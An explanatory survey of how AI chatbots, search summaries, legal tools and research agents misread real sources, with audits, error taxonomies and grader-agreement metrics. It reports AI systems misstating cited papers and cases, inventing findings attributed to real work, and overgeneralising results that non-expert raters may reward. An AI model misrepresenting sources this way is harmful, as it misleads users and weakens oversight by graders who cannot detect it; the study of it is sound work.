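# Measuring misreadings of real sources that only domain experts notice in AI answers

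## What a subtle misreading is and how it differs from an invented citation

AI chatbots and research assistants often cite sources in their answers, using links, footnotes or the names of papers. A citation to a work that does not exist is a fabricated citation. A subtle misreading misstates the contents of a real work, plausibly enough to survive an ordinary reading. Anyone with a library catalogue can expose a fabricated citation, but a subtle misreading passes that check because the work exists. Sometimes only a domain expert, meaning a person with professional or research competence in the exact subject of the answer, will notice the error.

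People also misread sources, and did so long before chatbots existed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) uses "citation inaccuracy" only for technical slips, such as a misspelled author name, and "quotation inaccuracy" for a claim that misrepresents its source. A "quotation" here is any passage that relies on a reference, whether or not it repeats the words. The paper pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong to some degree, with no improvement since the 1980s. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a bibliographic layer and a content layer. Its example of a content error that spread involves a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which later papers widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of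 addiction.

The distinction also matters for supervising AI. Non-expert raters, meaning people who lack competence in the subject whatever their general education, do much of the human grading of AI answers. If they cannot see subtle misreadings, they will reward answers that contain them. Research on scalable oversight addresses the more general problem of finding methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided.

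### Existence, support and adequacy

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on health information, Peng and Feng (2026) separate three questions about a cited claim: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and purpose. They argue that a displayed citation often answers only the first question, and not always reliably. To answer the second, someone has to compare the claim with the evidence in the source. The third depends on the study's design, age and population, and on the standing of the institution behind it. A chatbot could accurately summarise a small trial in adults and still give a parent a poor basis for dosing a child.

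Whether a source exists is the easiest of these to check. Automated tools already compare references with databases such as PubMed and CrossRef. *SemanticCite* (2025) notes that these tools can detect missing works and wrong bibliographic details but cannot establish whether a claim reflects the content of its source.

Studies differ on when a reference counts as hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no matching publication and the reference contained verifiably fabricated details. A missing venue or an omitted author did not count. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, applies the label to any citation with errors in two or more bibliographic fields, such as venue and identifier. A real paper cited with the wrong venue and identifier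 would therefore be a hallucination under *CiteAudit* but probably not under *Testing Our Foundations*, because a search would find the paper. The stricter definition separates invented works from real works cited with wrong details.

A small medical study counted invented citations separately from citations of real sources that did not contain the information. In *Prompt matters*, Warren, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) put questions about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition, to four chatbots in October 2023 and April 2024. Two reviewers checked 254 citations. In 108 cases the source was real and contained the information, and in 101 the source was invented. Another 28 citations named a real source that did not contain the information, and 16 had links that led to a different source that did. Checking only whether the sources existed would have caught the 101 but missed the 28, which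 made up about one in five of the 136 citations that correctly named a real source. These chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are long out of date, and their rate of invention is no guide to current systems. But a developer could eliminate invented citations without reducing how often real sources lack the information they are cited for.

The 28 are unsupported claims, meaning the cited source does not back them, whether or not they are true. This class is wider than misreading because it includes facts that a chatbot states correctly but cites to the wrong document, which researchers who study legal AI tools call misgrounded answers. In a subtle misreading, the chatbot misstates what the source says.

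### A description that became a recommendation

A well-documented example comes from human writing. *What about N?* (Carlsen and Glenton, 2011) reviewed 220 health papers from 2008 that used focus groups, which are moderated group discussions run to collect data. It examined how many groups researchers ran and how they justified the number. The mean was 8.4, the median 5 and the range 1 to 96, and 183 of the papers gave no explanation for the number. Carlsen and Glenton recommended no number themselves, and suggested that the poor reporting might reflect a lack of clear, evidence-based guidance.

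*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of miscitation from a paper that reported running three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies", and cited a review of focus group studies as one of two references. The review exists and is on topic, and 29 of the studies it covers used exactly three groups. But 24 of those 29 gave no reason for the number, and the review never recommends three. The paper presented a description of what researchers do as a recommendation of what they should do. Even if it had said accurately that many published studies use three groups, that would not show that three were enough for its own study.

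*When “Normal” Becomes Normative* (2019) assessed 205 articles that referred to the 2011 review and found descriptive information misrepresented as normative in 50.7% of them. The review's authors conducted this follow-up because they had noticed other researchers using their figures in this way, so the rate describes a single paper already known to be misused. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of single sources from their pooled estimate because they were concerned about this kind of selection.

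Carlsen and Glenton had found a related error in their own sample. One paper they reviewed used three groups and cited the methodologist Morgan for the view that just a few are sufficient. When Carlsen and Glenton checked, they found that Morgan had written that most studies use four to six groups, and that the number should rise with more categories of participant and less standardised questions.

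An AI answer can also attribute an invented finding to a real source, which falls between this kind of distortion and a fabricated citation. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude responded in April 2026 that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. For the paper, *Rhyme and reason* (2018), Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol and interpreted the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. They did not study memory. Claude also misdated the paper to 2019.

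Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his. He writes that with somebody else's paper, he would have had no way of knowing from the summary alone. But a reader who opened the paper and looked for the 27% would find nothing like it, and could see this without training in phenomenology. Illingworth adds that invented references have nearly stopped in his own use, and that he now sees overclaims instead, such as a correlation reported as a cause or a limitation presented as a key finding. This is one man's experience, but a reader can miss errors like these even with the paper open.

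### The nine categories of VeriCite

The VeriCite taxonomy, from Liu and colleagues in November 2026, is the most detailed classification of such errors so far. Two researchers in natural language processing independently distorted 20 citation sentences, compared the results and drafted categories from the patterns. They then checked the draft against earlier schemes, including one based on real errors in biomedical papers, and replaced a vague "misinterpretation" category with two more specific ones. Finally, they searched published papers until they had a real example of every category except "other". The Twitter example in the table is their own illustration, and the rest come from published papers.

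| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Needs semantic understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | A key figure changes | The source has 23% for early deaths and loss to follow-up; the citing paper has 32% for loss to follow-up | No |
| Opposite | The direction flips | The source reports a protein as most abundant in the colon of mice; the citing paper reports none in the gut | No |
| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | "Device getting to know" for "machine learning" | No |
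| Entity error | A name or other specific detail changes | Diabetic retinopathy becomes diabetic macular oedema | No |
| Over-generalisation | A specific finding becomes a broad one | Difficulties in analysing sentiment on Twitter become difficulties on all social media | Yes |
| Over-specific | A general finding becomes a narrow one | The focus-group case | Yes |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | A study of body-mass index, heart disease and stroke, with cancer added in the citing paper | Yes |
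| No evidence | Nothing in the source supports the claim | A paper on moth pheromones as support for a claim about electronic devices | Yes |
| Other | None of the above fits | None | Unclassified |

The categories do not always fit. Liu and colleagues classify the focus-group case as "over-specific", but the citing authors turned a description into advice, an error that has little to do with breadth and that no category covers. Over-generalisation also needs a wider definition for AI summaries than the table gives. It should mean stating a finding more broadly than the study's sample, conditions or design allows.

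The VeriCite dataset also cannot show how common each error is, because its errors were planted so that graders could be scored against known answers, and their proportions reflect how researchers assembled the dataset. Of its 1,453 citations, 949 are incorrect. Of those, 431 are labelled "no evidence", while over-generalisation, over-specific and partial evidence, the categories closest to subtle misreading, total 160.

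He and colleagues sort content errors by severity instead. An error is major if the source is unrelated to the claim, never discusses it, gives different values or states the opposite. It is minor if the source clearly supports at least part of the claim, but the claim goes too far through over-generalisation, extrapolation or overstated strength. Many subtle misreadings would count as minor. The label describes how far a claim departs from its source and doesn't predict harm, since a modest exaggeration of a drug's safety is easier to believe than a wild one.

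### Which errors need an expert

The VeriCite split does not separate errors that only experts catch from errors that anyone can catch. Recognizing that a finding about Twitter has been stretched to all social media requires semantic understanding, but any careful reader with the passage in view can do it. Recognizing that diabetic retinopathy has been swapped for diabetic macular oedema supposedly requires none, because the words differ, but a reader who knows nothing about eye disease may well take them for two names for one condition.

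Some distortions are plain to anyone who checks the source, even without medical training. Baethge and Jergas repeat an old example in which a paper referred to "42 patients" where its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Other misreadings stay hidden from readers who don't know the research methods involved. Suppose an AI summary of Carlsen and Glenton's review stated that 28 of the 220 studies had run focus groups until saturation, the point at which new groups yield nothing new. The abstract contains the number 28 next to the word "saturation", but it is the number of studies whose authors claimed saturation. Carlsen and Glenton judged that 15 of those 28 had not reported it convincingly. Saturation, properly used, requires researchers to analyse each round of data before they collect the next. A reader who doesn't know this might not notice the difference between claiming saturation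 and reaching it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), built on scientists' judgements of AI answers about their own papers, lists subtle methodological and chronological misrepresentations among the errors found. Readers also need to know later work, mostly to judge adequacy, because a paper's own text doesn't show whether other researchers have since overturned it.

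Expertise can also show that a statement that looks wrong is acceptable. One VeriCite citation describes a dataset as including "user questions", but the source passage mentions only a training set for an "intent classifier". The annotators accepted the citation as a borderline case because they knew that such a classifier works on users' questions or intents. A grader who did not know the term might reasonably have flagged it.

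### Scoring graders and counting errors

A grader can therefore fail by missing real errors or by flagging correct statements, and each failure needs its own measure. The detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that a grader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the grader flags. The detection rate isn't enough by itself, because a grader who flagged everything would score 100% without telling errors from correct statements. Suppose researchers plant 10 errors among 100 statements, and a grader flags 8 of the 10 errors and 9 of the 90 correct statements. The detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, but more than half of the 17 flags are wrong.

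The detection gap is the difference between experts' and non-experts' detection rates on the same material. If experts catch 8 of 10 planted errors and non-experts catch 5, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap may depend on whether graders are instructed to comment freely or to work through a checklist of error types (primed grading).

With real AI answers nobody holds the answer key. Researchers then often report how far graders agree with each other, usually as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

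kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare. If two graders each flag 10% of statements at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Graders who flag at that rate and agree on 90% therefore have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement. Baethge and Jergas found an average of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported kappa, and He and colleagues' three annotators reached about 0.75. The VeriCite annotators reached 0.763 on one part of their data and 0.634 on another, but these samples were small, at 15 and 49 citations. A high kappa doesn't prove that graders are accurate, because two non-experts who overlook the same errors can agree perfectly.

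The error rate also depends on the unit of counting. A statement-level rate is the share of statements with an error, and a response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one. If 5% of statements are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-statement answer contains an error is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Someone reporting on the same system could use either figure.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. At a 5% statement-level error rate, 20-statement answers contain one error each on average. If errors are spread evenly, one to an answer, 100% of answers are faulty. That share falls to 25% if each faulty answer has four errors, and to 5% if every statement in a faulty answer is wrong. Converting the statement-level rate into an answer-level rate therefore requires knowing how errors cluster.

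The same problem has affected studies of human citations for decades. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* showed that most of the original studies had divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references checked and reported the result as a percentage. Authors often cite the same reference several times, on average 1.56 times by Baethge and Jergas's count, so this method inflates the error rate. Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2015, reported a total error rate of 25.4%. When they reanalyzed its 28 studies using estimates of the missing numbers of quotations, the rate fell to 17.0%.

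## Audits that check each claim against its cited source

Researchers audit AI answers at scale by opening the source cited for each sentence and checking whether it supports that sentence. They have done this with medical chatbots, legal research tools, Google's AI summaries and agents that write long research reports. None of the studies below measured what share of the errors only an expert would notice. Most counted unsupported claims, a wider class than subtle misreadings, so their rates have to be broken down by type of error before they are of much use for measuring subtle misreadings.

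### From an answer to an error rate

Auditors split an answer into statements, open the cited sources, judge whether they support each statement, and add up the results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared.

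The researchers used a language model to split each overview into single claims that a reader could understand on their own, with names in place of pronouns. Two graduate students then compared the lists of claims with the original text for 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were badly formed, but the model had left out another 273, about a sixth of the total, so any errors in those would not be counted.

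Cited sources can be hard to retrieve. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms, so claims based on videos from those sites looked unsupported. In other cases, an overview might give the correct temperature, but the cited weather forecast would change before the crawler saved the page, so the checker would find a different number. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mostly because of such changes.

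The judging step used five labels. A claim was "clear" if a source backed it explicitly and "vague" if a source backed it only in broader terms, and both counted as supported. It was "omitted" if no source mentioned it, "incorrect" if a source contradicted it, and "ambiguous" if the sources conflicted. One overview said the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at about 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and another gave a typical running time, so the claim was labeled vague and counted as supported, though a stricter auditor could call it a misreading.

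Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support, and 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent and every overview had the average 13 claims, about 78% of overviews would contain one. Errors therefore seem to cluster in some overviews, although differences in length explain part of the gap.

### What the SourceCheckup figures combine

The best-known rates of unsupported claims come from medicine. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a pipeline called SourceCheckup to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses, and sometimes contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses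 contained at least one unsupported statement.

Those last two numbers are consistent only if the answers were very short or the errors were concentrated in some of them. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of containing an error, an answer of five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one.

Doctors checked the pipeline's judgements. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 did the checking and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that the doctors agreed with one another less often. Software can apparently compare a medical statement with a web page about as consistently as doctors can. These results don't show how many of the errors only a doctor would notice. Measuring that would require a second group of graders without medical training.

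The 50% to 90% range also mixes misread sources with dead links. The earlier version covered five models, and four of them often gave web addresses that did not work. The fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not have this problem. A statement with a dead link has no support, but no source has been misread. The 30% for GPT-4o with web search is therefore more useful for measuring misreadings, although it also includes true statements attached to the wrong page.

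These models are now outdated, but the figures still circulate. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) repeats them in a November test of AI tools on 102 articles. It also describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. If that holds more widely, a citation is weak evidence that the model used the source.

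### Wrong law, and right law with the wrong case

Studies of legal research tools give clearer evidence, because lawyers graded the answers by hand and separated two kinds of failure. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which all retrieve legal documents before writing, and compared them with GPT-4. The team registered its 202 questions in advance, so that it could not select the ones the tools answered badly, and ran them between March and May 2024.

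In the study by Magesh and colleagues, graders first decided whether an answer was correct and, if it was, whether its citations supported it. For example, an answer that denies that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is incorrect. An answer that affirms the right and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established it, is correct and grounded, but one that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. The study called an answer hallucinated if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. A correct answer with no citation counted as incomplete rather than hallucinated, because it made no false claim about a source.

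The graders relied on their own legal expertise and did not let the AI tools check their own answers. One of three people scored each answer. A fourth person, who knew the method only from the written criteria, rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original score on 85.4% of them, for a kappa of 0.77.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three, which is the source of the often-quoted range of 17% to 33%. Ask Practical Law AI had a lower rate partly because it often didn't answer; 62% of its responses were incomplete, and only 19% were accurate. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to contain a mistake. Measuring errors per statement instead of per answer might have narrowed the gap between Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI.

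The headline rates combine incorrect and misgrounded answers, and subtle misreadings can fall under either. Many of the incorrect answers cited real cases but misstated them. Westlaw's tool stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in the online world Second Life. The opinion contains nearly those words, but they describe an announcement by the defendant. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but the court struck down the law in that case.

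In both cases, a reader who searched the opinion for the claim would find matching text. They would see the error only if they knew which parts of an opinion report facts or arguments and which parts decide the case. Another answer from Westlaw's tool gave the holding of a three-judge panel correctly but credited it to the full Ninth Circuit, which had overruled the panel. Noticing that error requires knowing how American appeals courts work.

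Other errors took much less expertise to notice. Westlaw's tool also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which anyone who knows which court ranks higher would doubt. Asked about the notable opinions of a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by somebody else. Magesh and colleagues judged misuse of real cases "subtler and more difficult to spot" than invention, but they did not show the answers to non-lawyers, so the share of errors that only a lawyer would notice is unknown.

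### The 2026 measurements

Xu and colleagues provide the largest recent count, and their labels roughly separate misreadings from other unsupported claims. Of all claims, 7.0% appeared in no source, 2.7% contradicted a source and 1.4% had sources that disagreed with each other. The contradictions are closest to misreading and make up about a quarter of the unsupported claims. Many of the rest may be true. For example, one overview stated that Coachella tickets were on sale through the seller AXS, while the cited pages named other sellers.

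The 11.0% probably overstates bad sourcing. The rate would fall to about 5.3% if every doubtful claim in an overview that cited an unread social or video page were supported there. Just over half of the searches were about sport, and few would have required specialist knowledge to check. Even so, one contradiction involved a small technical difference. An overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. A reader who thought these were the same would not notice the contradiction.

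A later audit of the same product found a much higher rate of unsupported statements. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A small classifier model rated 47.1% of the statements it could score as supported by the cited pages. After correcting for the classifier's strictness, the team estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. That leaves about 43% unsupported, compared with about 5% in the health category of the earlier audit.

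The eightfold difference between the two audits probably reflects how they were done, rather than an equivalent decline in Google's product over the summer. The earlier audit had only 74 health overviews, prompted by short trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. Xu and colleagues let any page cited anywhere in the overview support a claim, whereas Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page attached to that statement. A statement supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the overview would therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Agnoli and colleagues' human coders also accepted 67 of 100 sample statements, while the classifier accepted 54.

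One unsupported statement appeared in an overview answering a parent whose child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did. The parent could find this out by reading the pages, but would need medical knowledge to judge whether the advice was sound.

Agnoli and colleagues tested the second question separately, using GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. They found a correlation of only 0.01 between how well sources supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. One explanation they offer is that the model composes an answer from what it learned in training and finds citations afterwards, which would fit the work by van Dort and Heuss. The rate of unsupported claims therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate of wrong answers, or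 the reverse.

The physicians' criteria also suggest that graders find errors a broad instruction misses when an expert has told them which mistake to look for. On a general criterion that an answer contain no factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made it. Among the overviews that had passed the general check, 28% made the claim. These were medical errors, however, and the team did not trace them to misread sources.

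*OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave AI agents unsolved biomedical research questions, then checked whether the citations in their answers existed and whether they supported the claims. Nearly all the citations existed, although one model, GLM-5.1, often made up clinical trial numbers. Of the 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second judging model put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%, so the result depends on which model judges, even for this crudest category.

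Subtle misreadings ought to fall in the large middle category of partially supported claims. A claim that stretches a mouse study to humans would be partially supported, but so would a harmless sentence that combines two facts and cites one paper for each. Someone with biomedical training would have to separate the two, and until then the 46.7% is at best an upper bound on one kind of misreading.

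*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes from reference material. The quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully established only 37.1% of its claims. When another model searched the sections Opus had read for the missing evidence, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. After the same search, the share was above 92.5% for GPT-5.4 and two smaller OpenAI models. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poor quoting of text that did support the claims, which suggests that many claims an audit marks as not fully supported can be harmless. A model told to look for supporting evidence may accept a passage that a clinician would reject, so the true shares after the search could be lower.

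### How errors travel through research agents

Deep research systems can misrepresent a source at more stages because they divide the work among several AI agents. Some agents search and summarise pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences back through three open-source systems, using 20 research tasks.

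The method starts from a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. It compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator changed the content or lost a citation, the search ends there. If the orchestrator passed the material on faithfully, the method moves back to the agent that supplied it, and so on until it finds the origin of the error or reaches a web page.

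Cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. These scores are a poor measure of misreading because a sentence can fail for wrong content, an incomplete citation or a missing one. MS-Agent's final report, for example, sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original documents. Content that the agent's inputs did not support accounted for only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent, compared with about 31% in AI-Q and 95% in TrajectoryKit.

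Multiplying the failure rates by these shares suggests that roughly 13% of AI-Q's sentences, 8% of MS-Agent's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's had unsupported content. MS-Agent looks much worse than AI-Q on citations but slightly better on content.

The tracing also shows where errors enter the content. Agents that extracted or summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of the output that Hirsch and colleagues sampled. AI-Q's researcher agent, which writes notes from several documents, made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, most of them in content. The agents also ran on different models, so combining documents may not be the only cause. Replacing the notes with raw extracts raised the share of supported sentences in AI-Q from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 tasks, though each figure had a standard error of about four percentage points.

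Some errors passed through several agents unchanged. In one chain, a search agent made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator agents repeated it accurately. Comparing only the last two steps would not have revealed the error. Human citation errors spread in the same way when authors copy a claim from a paper that misread its source.

TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, tended to invent precise statistics and cite real pages for them. A patient reader could catch this by opening the page and looking for the number, but a long report may have a hundred such sentences to check. A quick judgement of overall quality doesn't help, because TrajectoryKit's reports scored close to MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality. The annotators who validated the tracing were graduate students used to reading academic papers, and the study did not measure which errors other readers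 would have missed.

### Growing, or a larger share of what remains

An apparent shift from inventing sources to misreading them could mean that AI systems make more misreadings per statement, or only that misreadings make up more of the remaining errors. In the Peyronie's disease study by Warren and colleagues, 22% of faulty citations were to real sources that lacked the cited information, counting only these and citations to invented sources. Without the invented sources, that share would have been 100%, with no additional errors.

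Some models still invent references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and compared 69,557 citations with three scholarly databases. The share without a match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Every model invented more references when asked for recent work than for classics. These rates are somewhat too high, because a second check found that 8 of 75 references counted as invented were real.

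Naser's models relied on what they had learned in training. Systems that look up sources behave differently, as the dead links in the SourceCheckup study and the real citations in *OpenBioRQ* indicate. The *Jr. AI Scientist* report (2025) describes a similar pattern in papers written by an autonomous research system. The papers cited only works that exist but had other faults of citation and interpretation. The report covers one system and does not give the share of faults that only a specialist would notice.

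Both kinds of error can occur together. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* had GPT and Gemini draft updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Reviewers found 62 errors in GPT's drafts, including 12 invented studies and 15 cases of wrong data from a study, and 36 errors in Gemini's. Both models overstated evidence by calling modest effects "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented early-phase results as standard care. A reader can catch a wrong number by checking the paper, but it takes some medical training to know that an early-phase trial is too little evidence to change standard care, so these overstatements are good candidates for the subtle kind. The reviewers did not test who else would have noticed them.

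To show that misreadings are growing, researchers would have to put the same questions to successive models, give them the same access to sources and use the same judge. The existing audits differ on all of these.

| Audit | Systems and date | Who judged support | What lacked support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three legal tools, March to May 2024 | Researchers with legal expertise | 17% to 33% of answers, including answers that misstated the law |
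| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search, published April 2025 | Automated pipeline, validated by doctors | About 30% of statements |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March to April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, validated by graduate students | 11.0% of claims |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Three open-weight models, published June 2026 | Language models | 15.9% of real citations, plus 46.7% with partial support |
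| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, September 2026 | Classifier model, validated by human coders | About 43% of cited statements |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three research agents, 2026 | GPT-5 mini, validated by graduate students | 41% to 93% of sentences that needed a citation |

The results can appear to show a dramatic improvement or a collapse, depending on which two rows are compared. The evidence supports the narrower claim that misreadings and other failures of support make up a larger share of citation errors in systems that search for sources, because those systems now rarely invent sources. It remains unknown whether a given statement is more likely to be a misreading than it was in 2024.

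The total number of misreadings that people encounter has almost certainly risen. Google launched AI Overviews only in 2024, and more than two billion people now see them. The spring 2026 sample contained about one claim that contradicted a cited source for every three overviews.

### Why court records undercount misrepresented cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors in filings. He codes fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities separately, which is close to the distinction between invention and misreading. The database is a good source of real examples that had consequences, but it includes only errors that somebody caught, and some kinds are much easier to catch than others.

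An opposing lawyer who cannot find a cited case in any legal database has nearly proved that it does not exist, and can expose a false quotation with a text search. To expose a misrepresented case, the lawyer has to read it, understand what the court decided and persuade a judge that the filing went beyond fair argument. Lawyers overstated what precedents held long before they had AI, so a judge may treat such a misreading as weak advocacy and never ask what software produced it.

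For example, suppose that filings contain 100 fabricated cases and 100 misrepresented ones, and that courts catch 90% of the fabrications and 20% of the misrepresentations. The record would then show 90 fabrications and 20 misrepresentations, so misrepresentations would make up half of the errors but only 18% of the entries.

The same selection makes trends hard to interpret. More entries for misrepresentation could mean that AI tools misread more cases or that judges have learned to look for it. The bias could also get worse as tools improve and fabricate fewer cases, because a fabricated citation gives a court reason to examine every other citation in the filing. The entries cannot be used to estimate what share of misrepresentations only a lawyer would notice, since the ones everybody missed are not in the data.

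### The human error rate

The human error rate against which AI answers can be compared is higher than one might expect. Baethge and Jergas estimate that about 17% of quotations in medical articles are wrong to some degree. Their 2015 meta-analysis rated 11.9% as seriously wrong, but that figure is probably too high because it comes from the same counting method that inflated that study's total.

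The AI error rate is either close to the human total or far above it, depending mostly on how a reviewer treats claims that go somewhat beyond their source. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of real citations were to the wrong paper, which is close to the human total. But the human total includes minor errors, and if partial support counts as a minor error, the AI figure rises to 62.6%.

Medical authors choose their own sources, usually know the field, and have editors and reviewers who may remove some mistakes before publication, whereas an AI Overview reaches the reader seconds after the question. The 11.0% rate for AI Overviews is lower than the human rate, but it comes largely from claims about matches, films and prices, which are easier to get right than a summary of a clinical trial. The pooled human rates do not separate out the errors that only a specialist would notice, either, so they cannot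 show whether AI misreadings are harder to notice than those already in the literature.

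## Comparisons of AI summaries with the papers they summarise

Many of the failures in those audits came from dead links, changed pages or true statements with the wrong citation, rather than from misreading. Researchers can rule out these causes by giving a model one paper and asking for a summary. The model then has the text of a real source, so any distortion is a misreading. Most studies of this kind have looked at over-generalisation.

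### Three ways to broaden a finding

For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were widely used when the study began in January 2024, and the team tested six newer ones in March 2025.

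Two coders with expertise in corpus analysis and science communication checked each text's statements of results for three features. The first was a generic statement, which describes a whole category of people or things in the present tense and gives no quantity. The second was any result in the present tense, since the past tense limits a result to the sample. The third was advice. The coders classed a text's conclusion as "generalised" if they found at least one of these features and "restricted" if they found none. The examples below are shortened versions of sentences Peters and Chin-Yee published, with some medical terms put into plain words.

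| What changes | Abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| A result in a defined group becomes a generic statement | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin in preventing blood clots after hip or knee replacement. (LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
| The past tense becomes the present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase extra heartbeats. (ChatGPT-3.5) |
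| A finding becomes advice | The findings have immediate implications for government communicators. | Government communicators should consider more formal designs. (Claude 2) |

A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Agreement was high partly because the coders only compared wording, which required no medical judgement. They did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

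### Rates by model and prompt

The most quoted result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B over-generalised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the net increase in generalised conclusions between the 100 medical abstracts and their summaries. Twenty of the abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, and under one of the prompts 93 of LLaMA's 100 summaries did, which gives 73%. The Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%.

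Counting the individual summaries that added a broad claim gives similar results, at 29% to 73% for the same three models. No more than 7% of the newer models' summaries made the opposite error of narrowing a general conclusion.

The multidisciplinary abstracts gave little opportunity for this kind of error, because 88 of the 100 were already general. A possible reason comes from the 2026 study *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, in which a language model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. A present-tense conclusion may be unusual in some fields but normal in others.

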